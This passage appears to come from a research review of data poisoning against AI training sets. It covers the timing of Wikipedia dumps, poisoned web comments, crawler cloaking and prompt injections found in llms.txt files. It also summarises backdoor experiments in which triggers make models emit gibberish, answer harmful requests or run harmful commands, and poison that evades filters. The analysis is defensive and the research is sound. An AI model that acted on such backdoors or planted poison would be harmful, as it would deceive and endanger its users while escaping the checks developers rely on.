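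The researchers also needed to know how long a bad edit lasts. They collected every edit from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by the phrases editors typically use to describe them, assuming that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. They made no edits themselves because they considered it unethical to vandalise articles for a test. Volunteers had removed about half of the bad edits within five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour and about 10% more than a day.

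The team used the timing predictions and these removal times to calculate the chance that a single well-timed edit would get into the dump. This chance averaged 6.5% across all articles.

Carlini and colleagues say an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The attacker would have to edit every article, and the researchers acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on vandals' addresses, which their calculation leaves out, would probably prevent this. The figure is more useful as a success rate, meaning that about 65 of every 1,000 bad edits would end up in the dump if nobody stopped the vandal first.

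The true rate could be higher, because the team allowed only one attempt per article and counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest time the program could have copied the article and survived until the latest possible time. But they chose the timing that worked best on the same data they were testing, which an attacker could not do in advance. They think more historical data would largely make up for this.

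A bigger uncertainty is whether ordinary bad edits resemble deliberate poison. The sample includes only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so it omits false statements that nobody noticed, which would have entered every later dump. It also includes honest mistakes and the losing side of editors' disputes. Hundreds of similar edits made on the same day would probably attract attention faster than a typical bad edit.

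The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of the languages had a higher rate than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the time of capture easier to predict. The lowest rates are weak evidence of safety, because where people edit rarely, the history shows only roughly when the program copied each article, and the team's cautious method then produces a very low rate. The researchers were not active Wikipedia contributors in any language, and they expect that their lists of phrases missed some reversions.

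Poison in a smaller Wikipedia could also do more damage, because developers have less text from other sources in that language. The multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

### Random order and hold periods

Carlini and colleagues propose processing articles in random order. A bad edit would then get in only if the program reached the article before a volunteer repaired it. If removal takes Δ hours and the dump takes *T* hours, the chance of this is about Δ/*T*. Carlini and colleagues put the average removal time at 2.5 hours. For a dump spread over 24 hours, the chance is 2.5/24, or about 10%, so random order would protect about 90% of articles.

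The 10% success rate under random order can't be compared directly with the team's lower estimate of 6.5% for the existing order, because the 6.5% is a deliberately cautious minimum, while the 10% comes from a simple average. A fairer comparison is probably with the 32% of bad edits that lasted more than an hour, since an attacker who could predict the copying time to within an hour might hope for a success rate approaching that. On this rough comparison, random order would prevent about two thirds of successful attacks.

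Some edits also last much longer than the average removal time. An edit that outlasts the whole dump is captured whatever order the articles are copied in, and about 10% of the edits in the sample lasted more than a day. Some edits that last several hours would be captured too, so the real protection is probably somewhat below 90%. It would be weaker still if attackers used new accounts to keep restoring their edits. On a small Wikipedia that takes only minutes to copy, random order would make almost no difference unless Wikimedia also spread the copying over a much longer period.

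A hold period seems better, but Wikimedia would have to apply only the corrections that trusted moderators made during the wait. Otherwise, an attacker could use the wait to delete good text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%.

A hold period works even if the attacker knows the schedule, and a one-day delay matters little when dumps come out monthly. The main practical difficulty is deciding whose corrections to trust. The reviewers accepted the paper but said it could have discussed this more.

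Neither defence works if nobody notices the bad edit. The 90% figure covers only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so the share of all bad edits must be lower. Carlini and colleagues warn that quiet articles and languages with few moderators would remain more exposed, and that an attacker might make gradual changes that look reasonable to people but still affect a model.

### How Wikimedia makes dumps now

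Wikimedia has replaced much of the system that Carlini and colleagues studied. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia decided in January 2026 to publish files from a new system and retire two of the main types of text dump from the old one. The Wikimedia Foundation's download page now directs users to the new files, called "content file exports".

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes a table that holds the current version of every page on every wiki. Wikimedia updates the table daily and makes exports from it. A continuous stream of records brings recent edits into the new system, so the export apparently no longer depends on programs that go through the live articles in order.

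The timing estimates from 2022 therefore don't apply to the new exports. It is unclear whether the time of capture has become harder to predict, since a table that updates on a regular schedule could be predictable too. The old system still produces a file of articles and templates that AI developers have often used, and the system's developers have no plans to remove that file. The 2022 analysis may still be roughly right for it.

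Wikimedia does not appear to have adopted random order or a hold period, although its researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* cites reliability as a reason for the new system and does not mention poisoning.

The new exports come with better hashes. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records that a developer suggested abandoning MD5 and SHA-1, and that each export now includes a list of SHA-256 hashes. A client can use the list to detect a damaged download or a copy altered by a mirror site.

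Clients could create a hold period themselves, because Wikimedia also exports the full history of every page. A client could use the most recent version of each article that had remained unchanged for at least a day. This would exclude most short-lived vandalism, but busy articles would be slightly out of date. Processing the histories would also be a lot of work. A bot operator complains in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem* about having to handle "terabytes of text", and Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists duplicate rows among the faults in the new history data.

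### Comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia is a small part of language models' training data. It accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, while Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents available to Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could poison Common Crawl's pages through comment sections, where strangers can add text to websites they don't control. The attacker would not need to predict when the crawler will arrive, because a comment can stay on a page for years.

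Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in a finished training set. It multiplies three probabilities: that the page accepts comments, that the comment is still there after software extracts the page's text, and that the page passes the developer's filters. The table shows the three stages of filtering separately. Each percentage is a share of what passed the previous step.

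| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

For the first step, the team searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for the code of common comment systems. The result probably overstates how many pages an attacker could use, because some websites display old comments but accept no new ones, and others block automated posts or have a moderator approve each comment. In a separate count of pages with comments, only 23% had a form that people could use without an account. Including only those pages would reduce the final estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Neither count is very reliable, because the two are hard to reconcile.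 The separate count covers half as many archive files but lists 372,883 pages with comments, more than twice as many pages as the main search examined.

Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned comments survive text extraction. To avoid posting on real websites, they replaced the existing comments in stored pages with poisoned ones, which were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the program that Dolma 3's developers use to extract a page's text and discard menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived. They also posted comments on private test websites and confirmed that these appeared in the code a crawler would save.

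The filters removed far more. The rule-based ones reject pages for reasons such as a blocked address, an unusual length, too many symbols or too much repetition. The language filter keeps pages that are probably in English. The quality filter gives each page a score and compares it with a threshold for the page's topic. Only 5.5% of the pages passed all three stages, so the full calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

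If someone posted a poisoned comment on every page that allowed comments, about one in every 750 pages in the crawl (0.13%) would carry one into the training set. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison is loose, because the 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering while Wikipedia's share is of the finished collection, and because a short comment is only a small part of a page.

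An attacker would not need to poison that many pages, because 250 were enough to create a backdoor in a separate experiment. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 through. They believe automated commenting could do this, but they did not test how many comments real websites would block or delete.

The estimate also depends on one set of filters, and other developers may use stricter or looser ones. AI companies' own crawlers may visit different pages than Common Crawl does. Google notes that Common Crawl leaves out most social media, so a company that collects those sites would have many more strangers' comments in its data.

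### Why advertisements failed as a route

Advertisements also put a stranger's words on websites, but Graf and colleagues found that those words do not get into the text that crawlers collect. A website that uses an advertising network normally sends a page with an empty space and a short script. The reader's browser runs the script, which holds an auction and fetches the winning advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running the script, so the saved copy does not contain the advertisement.

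The team examined more than a million advertising spaces on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. About 93% were empty and 0.15% contained image banners. The team could not classify most of the rest, and found no text advertisements.

Some crawlers do run a page's code, so the team also loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. This filled most of the spaces, but 76% of them held advertisements in separate frames, whose contents browsers hide from the surrounding page for security. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray pieces of code, with none from advertisers.

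These results cover only advertisements that networks place automatically. The team excluded sponsored articles and other advertising that a website's owner approves, which can be part of the page's ordinary text. An advertiser could presumably get false claims into a snapshot through such advertising, but would have to persuade or deceive each owner.

### Pages made for crawlers

Owners who poison their own websites can also hide the poison from human visitors. Crawlers usually identify themselves when they request a page, so a server can send them a different page than it sends people. According to webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026), the security company JFrog described such a technique in August 2025. In October, another company, SPLX, showed that AI systems would repeat invented content that a website served only to their crawlers.

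If a website serves poison only to crawlers, a snapshot keeps the poisoned version, while someone who checks the live site in a browser sees a harmless page. A link list gives slightly more protection. If the client's software looks like an ordinary browser, it will receive the harmless version, which will fail the hash check. A snapshot provider could also request a sample of pages twice, once as a crawler and once as a browser, and compare the results. Many harmless pages would also differ between the two visits, so someone would have to review the differences.

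In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began encouraging website owners to poison crawlers. It offers links that owners can hide in their pages to lead crawlers to a supply of bad data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

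A week after the launch, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many owners would take part and whether AI companies could easily remove the data. There is still no public evidence that any of it reached a trained model. To reach one, the data would have to enter a crawl and get past a developer's filters, and the organisers cannot see whether it did.

Other campaigns have had visible effects, but probably not through training. Members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI spread the story that US Vice President J.D. Vance died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) puts the group's following at 46,000. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the search engine gave an AI-written answer stating that Vance had infected President Trump and that both were dead. DuckDuckGo uses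 other companies' models to summarise search results, so the models could repeat the story without having trained on it.

In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a false article about competitive hot-dog eating and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, these chatbots also seem to have found the article through live search, because developers do not normally collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day. A snapshot would have no effect on either incident, because live search retrieves pages when a user asks a question.

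Direct evidence shows that snapshots preserve some text aimed at machines. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 of these files and found that a few contained *prompt injections*, instructions intended to take control of an AI system that reads them. Search Engine Journal reports that four cases were genuine and that people had planted all four to make a point.

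Google also searched several of Common Crawl's monthly archives for known prompt injections. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that most came from individual website owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Prompt injections usually target an AI system that is browsing the web, so these searches reveal little about how many people are trying to poison training data. They would also miss a false claim written in ordinary prose.

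### Filters and agreement between websites

HalfLife gives a rough measure of how well ordinary filters detect poison. The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, but also 92.8% of similar pages with their original comments. So most of the poison disappeared because developers discard most such pages anyway. The filters judge a whole page, and one short comment rarely changes the result. This may also explain why Graf and colleagues could not significantly improve the comments' survival by having an AI model revise them repeatedly.

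Some developers have an AI model rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training, which removes certain kinds of poison. In a test on pages that had passed every filter, about 1% of passages of random characters survived the rewriting, as did 6.7% of specific trigger phrases and 65.3% of claims that one company or product was better than another. The claims survived more often because a good paraphrase preserves a statement's meaning, whether or not the statement is true.

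Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page. Removing them all would close this route, but would also discard useful discussions and corrections. A developer could instead filter comments more strictly, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. They also suggest comparing successive crawls and flagging new comments for closer checks. Waiting a few months before accepting new comments would work like Wikipedia's hold period, but only if somebody still moderates the site, since a bad comment on an abandoned blog could stay up indefinitely.

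Website owners and makers of comment software could also help. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, appears on 85% of the pages with comments that the team counted, so stricter default settings there could protect much of the web. None of these measures would stop owners from poisoning their own pages.

Another defence is to check whether different websites agree, which the NSA and its partners recommend for crawled data. Carlini and colleagues also suggest this, but leave the details to future work because the right method depends on how a developer processes and uses the data. Measuring how much a page has changed can't replace this check, because legitimate pages can change by any amount between crawls.

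Comment sections weaken this defence considerably, because one person can post the same claim on thousands of unrelated websites. A developer would need to count only text that each site's owner wrote or approved, and would still have to recognise when one person owns several sites. The method may work best for well-known facts, since many independent sources report them and a false version would stand out.

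Agreement is also awkward to combine with *deduplication*, the standard practice of removing repeated text so that a model doesn't see it too often. A developer who wants to use repetition as evidence would have to record how many sites carried each claim before deleting the copies.

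## Training experiments on how little poison is enough

Filters, hold periods and moderators all let some bad data through, so their value depends on how much poisoned data a model can train on without harm. Researchers study this by training models on data they have poisoned. They have found that tiny amounts of poison are enough to cause simple kinds of misbehaviour.

### A thousand pictures in LAION-400M

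Researchers had already poisoned models like CLIP by tampering with datasets of 3 million pictures, but they had assumed that the attacker could also write the captions. Someone who buys an expired domain controls only the pictures, and LAION-400M is more than a hundred times as large as those earlier datasets. Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attack would still work under those conditions.

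In "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", researchers chose captions whose pictures were on domains that anyone could have bought for $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these pictures in their own copy of the dataset, left the captions alone, and trained a model on the result. They tried to make the model put a particular picture in the wrong category, which worked 60% of the time. They also tried to make the content filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, flag a particular picture as unsafe, which worked more than 90% of the time.

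A thousand pictures are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, or about one in 400,000. Expired domains costing $60 a year hosted about 41 times as many pictures, though presumably not all of them had captions that suited an attack. The experiment used only one model, and the attacks changed how it classified chosen pictures, not its general behavior.

Poisoned pictures may also be easier to find than their small number suggests. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied backdoors that work on any picture containing the trigger. Poisoning 0.01% of the data can implant one in a CLIP model, while ordinary image classifiers generally need 1% to 10%. But the poisoned examples had few close neighbours in the model's internal representation of the data, so standard outlier detection methods could find them. Cleaning the smaller Conceptual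 Captions set this way takes up to 15 minutes on four graphics processors. At the same rate, LAION-5B would take about two and a half weeks.

Huang and colleagues also found an accidental backdoor in the original Conceptual Captions data, and a popular public model had learned it. A hash check would not remove this kind of backdoor, because it was already in the original.

### 250 documents

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers train a language model to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Larger models normally get more text. Poisoning studies used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. This made large models look fairly safe, because most attackers could not plant 0.1% of so much text.

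Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents constant instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained three models for each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the clean text, which brought the total to 72 models. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a certain phrase.

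A hundred documents were not enough for any model, but 250 worked at all four sizes. The researchers measured the gibberish by its *perplexity*, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 indicated noticeably worse text, and the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents showed increases of more than 200. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The largest model's training data contained only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to reach 0.1%.

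Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned *fine-tuning*, a later training stage that uses far fewer examples, so that the trigger made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting any text into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that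 turns a model into an assistant, or whether 250 documents could teach a model something more harmful.

### More harmful behaviour takes more poison

Later experiments suggest that 250 poisoned examples is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model issue hidden commands to other software. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when poison made up almost half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more.

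*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process of building an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to plant a backdoor that would make the agent run a harmful command on its user's machine. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples, trained them to prefer safe answers, and finally used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

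When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the backdoor survived every stage. The team gave each finished agent 32 tries at each of about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger. The smallest agent issued the harmful command at least once on 13.1% of the prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. On a single try, the largest issued it about half the time. The largest agent also did as well as an unpoisoned agent on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger, so a developer running those tests would have had no warning.

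However, the attack's success depended on the type of trigger and the style of poisoned document. A different type of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest agent, and a different style of document worked on at most 3.2%.

It also took far more poison than the gibberish did, since 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. No agent of any size issued it with 250 documents.

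Counting documents exaggerates the gap, because Hu and colleagues used documents averaging about 200 tokens, while Souly and colleagues used documents averaging about 1,680. Still, 2,500 of the short documents contain slightly more text than 250 of the long ones. Roughly the same amount of poisoned text that reliably produced gibberish therefore produced the harmful command on about one prompt in 70, even with 32 tries per prompt.

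It is also unclear whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for this behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the middle-sized agent issued the command on 20.8% of prompts after training on 40 billion tokens, while the largest did so on 0.8% after training on 100 billion. The larger amount of clean text may have contributed to the lower rate, but each figure comes from a single run. When the team repeated a run, results could vary widely, in one case from 24% to 84%.

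### What later training removes

Attackers can also use poison to change a model's opinions without any trigger. Graf and colleagues, who estimated that about one poisoned comment in 750 would reach a training set, also tested the effect of such comments on models. They trained five models on web text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They counted how often a model gave a statement favouring that company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

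The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after *instruction tuning*, a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer questions and follow requests.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
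| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the higher dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining one to three points may be partly due to chance. These comments were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. When the team removed the user and assistant labels to make the comments look like ordinary text, the comments had no lasting effect on the largest model.

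The results at the lower dose fit the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same percentage the largest model received 20 times as much poison as the smallest (about 520,000 tokens compared with 26,000). Before tuning, the largest model's preferences had shifted almost four times as far as the smallest model's.

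*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) gives less reassuring evidence on opinions. It reports that biased comparisons of products and facts persisted through later training, as did a gibberish backdoor whose poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens. Souly and colleagues point out that the larger models in that study trained on less text than is usual for their size, which may have made the poison harder to remove.

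A trigger probably explains part of why the harmful command survived while the opinions faded. Later training can correct a bias that shows up in everyday answers, but clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do little to make the model unlearn its response to it. Even so, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% in models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. Most of what remained then survived reinforcement learning. They had built the backdoor directly into the models, so backdoors learned from web data might give different results.

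### Poison that filters could not find

A developer would not need to know how much poison is harmful if a filter could find all of it before training. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show that filtering can fail even when the filter's operator knows exactly what to look for. They instructed a model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject and fine-tuned models on the rest. After this training, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, named the United Kingdom about half the time when asked for a favourite.

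The team tried 11 defences that work on the data. The main filters never caught more than 6% of the poisoned answers, even when given a full description of the attack and its subject. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced GPT-4.1's preference for the United Kingdom only from 50% to 44%. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the attack for one of four subjects.

This attack would be hard to carry out through a handful of web pages. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. In mixed datasets, the strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A more plausible danger is that a dishonest publisher releases a poisoned fine-tuning dataset, and hashes don't protect against that. Asking a trained model direct questions worked better as a defense than filtering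 the data. It flagged every model with the plain version of the attack, but also about 30% of clean models, and it worked much less well when the model showed the preference only in response to a trigger.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model gets worse overall at predicting clean text as the poisoned fraction of its training data grows, roughly following a power law. A few hundred bad pages in a huge crawl are therefore unlikely to make a model noticeably worse at everything, even if they can teach it one specific response.

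### How complete a check has to be

If an attack needs *n* poisoned items and a defence lets through a share *p*, the attacker has to plant about *n*/*p*. A filter that stops 90% of the poison raises the requirement from 250 documents to 2,500, and one that stops 99% raises it to 25,000. Adding more clean data does not raise it. Partial defences can be worthwhile because a vandal who has to make thousands of Wikipedia edits is much more likely to attract attention than one who makes a few hundred.

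The same reasoning applies to gaps in a hash check. Suppose an attacker had bought the domains behind 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M, and a client's check missed a random 1% of rows. About 410 replacements would get through, fewer than the 1,000 in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues. If the check missed 3%, about 1,230 would. An attacker is also unlikely to choose rows at random, since anyone can see which rows in a public list have no hash. Leaving 0.001% of Re-LAION-5B without hashes would expose 55,000 pictures. A client should therefore discard rows without a hash, and should not assume that an unchecked dataset is harmless because it is a small part of the total.

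It is much less certain how strict this standard needs to be for poison already in place at capture. The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent that Hu and colleagues built had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, because their attack grew stronger with model size. But the opinions that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models, so the effect of size may depend on the behaviour being planted. Many developers also end pretraining with a stage that emphasises high-quality data, and nobody knows how well poison survives it. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

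## Experiments on the cost of training on old data

A model that trains on a fixed dataset learns nothing from what people publish later. Old models therefore become clearly worse at predicting text about new software, but they do nearly as well as newer ones on mathematics and on tests of general ability.

### Eleven years of monthly snapshots

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) divided Common Crawl's archives from May 2013 to July 2024 into 114 monthly datasets and trained language models on them in order. Their main models have 3 billion parameters. In the longest runs, they trained a model on 110 billion tokens from the first month and then on about 3 billion from each later month. They tested versions of the model trained up to different dates on text from earlier months, the same month and later months.

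Data from some months is harder to predict than data from others, so the team compared every result with a reference model trained from scratch on all 114 months. The table shows how much higher the updated model's perplexity was than the reference model's. Higher perplexity means worse prediction. The figures come from a run that used only new data in each update.

| Text | Same month as the newest training data | Later months |
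|---|---|---|
| Web pages in general | −1% | 16% |
| News sites | 0% | 10% |
| Wikipedia pages | 2% | 6% |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 5% | 15% |
| Documentation for PyTorch | 0% | 19% |
| Documentation for NumPy | 7% | 7% |
| Mathematics answers | 3% | 1% |

Models without recent data did badly on the documentation for PyTorch, a software library that dates from 2016. For NumPy, a library from 1995, the most useful text was in older crawls, and the model improved until about 2016 and then slowly worsened through forgetting. The most useful mathematics also came from crawls before 2016.

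The right-hand column averages over gaps from one month to eleven years, so it is a poor measure of the penalty for a short delay. It also includes changes unrelated to facts. When the team looked only at names in Wikipedia articles, the penalty rose from about 3% to 7% in passages that had changed between dumps, but also from 3% to 6% in passages that had not.

On 22 tests of general knowledge and language understanding, the model trained only on the May 2013 crawl scored 48.5, compared with 50.6 for the reference model. The reference model was also trained on twice as much text, which probably explains part of that small difference.

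### Later and earlier experiments

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model (411 million parameters) on each year of three Common Crawl collections, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. Prediction got steadily worse as the gap between training and test years grew. The decline was faster when the training data was older than the test text than when it was newer. Developers always face the faster decline, because people use a model after its training data was collected.

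The team also compared training on everything up to a given year with training on only the last five years. Using only the recent data usually improved predictions of the following year's web pages and medical abstracts, but made no clear difference for scientific preprints. For a narrower task, classifying the causes of software vulnerabilities, they fine-tuned a model on a fixed number of examples. Drawing those examples only from the most recent year, rather than from all earlier years, raised accuracy on the next year's cases by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

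Some of this apparent ageing comes from a change in the crawler's coverage. In 2017 Common Crawl began visiting many more websites, and the number of sites in the three collections doubled or tripled. A model trained on the 2016 crawl does worse on later crawls partly because they cover different sites.

Two experiments from 2023 gave the first good estimates of the effect's size. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models, one each on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks involving news, Twitter posts and scientific papers. Each year between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by 0.41 points on average. The losses were largest on the two news tasks, at 0.59 and 0.73 points per year.

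Old fine-tuning data lowered scores by 2.84 points a year, about seven times as much as old pretraining data. Developers can replace fine-tuning data cheaply, so they can avoid most of the loss without a new crawl. Some loss would remain, because models with old pretraining data did worse even after fine-tuning on data from the right year. The age of the pretraining data had almost no effect on a model with 20 million parameters. Larger models may therefore lose more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

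*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data ends in 2020, with models trained on newer collections such as LAION-5B. CLIP was about 8% less accurate than the newer models at matching pictures from 2021 and 2022 with their captions, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. The models also differ in other ways, but only CLIP did worse on recent pictures than on those from 2014 to 2016, which suggests that the age of its data was the main reason for the gap.

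The age of the training data mattered much less for naming what a picture shows, because subjects such as dogs looked the same in 2022 as in 2014. CLIP's disadvantage was about 1% across all categories and 4% for motor vehicles, whose designs change.

### Why a new snapshot contains old text

Common Crawl records when it fetched a page, not when someone wrote it. A blog post from 2016 that is still online can appear in crawl after crawl, and websites that copied a Wikipedia article years ago rarely update their copies.

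*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) used monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 to find which month's versions each model predicted best. One model was trained on RedPajama, an open collection that includes a Wikipedia dump from March 2023, but it best predicted versions from the middle of 2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama was from before 2023, and most of it came from web crawls, not from the dump.

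Deduplication often misses extra copies of a text that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Another collection excluded every page on wikipedia.org but still contained Wikipedia articles from other sites. Only models trained on the Pile closely matched the date of their Wikipedia dump. The Pile deliberately includes its March 2020 dump three times, and when developers removed the repeats, the models matched an earlier date. A provider who wants a model to learn the current version of a text may therefore have to repeat that version on purpose.

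Old copies could also undo a correction. If another website copied a vandalised article before volunteers repaired it, next month's crawl may collect the vandalised text again, even though the new Wikipedia dump is clean.

The order of training matters as well. Developers usually shuffle crawls from different years together. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compared shuffling with training on crawls in date order, using models with 6 billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of text. The models were tested on about 7,000 four-choice questions whose answers change over the years, such as who coaches a basketball team. On questions about 2024, the shuffled model did little better than guessing, even though it had trained on crawls up to 2024, while the ordered model answered 38.6% correctly. The two models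 did equally well on general tests.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the ordered model trained on crawls from 2018 to 2025 and the shuffled one on crawls from 2020 to 2024. But the extra year of recent data can't explain the whole difference, because earlier versions of the ordered model, saved after each year's crawls, also did best on questions from just before their own data ended. This improvement came with a loss of older knowledge. Mixing text from 2020 into the end of training restored a little of it, but the model lost some newer knowledge.

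Even a model that has learned a new fact may not use it. Vietnam merged many of its administrative units in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on the changes. When a question gave no date, 12 of them answered with only the old unit in at least 89% of cases involving absorbed units. Many models could give the new answer if the question mentioned the reform. Models may default to the old answer because more has been written about the old units, though the study did not examine the training data.

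### Five ways to update a dataset

Most of the ways a provider or client can respond to ageing data give an attacker new opportunities. The table assumes that clients use stored copies or check hashes, except with live retrieval, which fetches content from the web when a user asks a question.

| Policy | When new content is checked | Age of the content on use | When tampering is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
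| One frozen release | Once, before release | Grows for as long as people use it | Before the only capture |
| Periodic releases, each hashed | Before each release | Starts again with each release | Before every capture |
| Additions to an append-only base | Before each addition | Old in the base, recent in the additions | Before each addition's capture |
| Continuous crawling with filters | Automatically, on arrival | Hours or days when it enters the dataset | At any time |
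| Live retrieval | During the request, if at all | As current as the page | At any time, including after training |

With one frozen release, the provider captures the data, checks it and publishes the hashes, then makes no further updates. An attacker who did not poison the data before the capture cannot do so afterwards, but any poison the provider missed stays in the dataset for every later client.

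The provider repeats those steps for each periodic release and makes a new list of hashes. It can compare hashes between releases to find the pages that changed and concentrate its checks on those. Each release also gives an attacker another capture to target, and clients have to decide when a new version is trustworthy enough to replace the old one.

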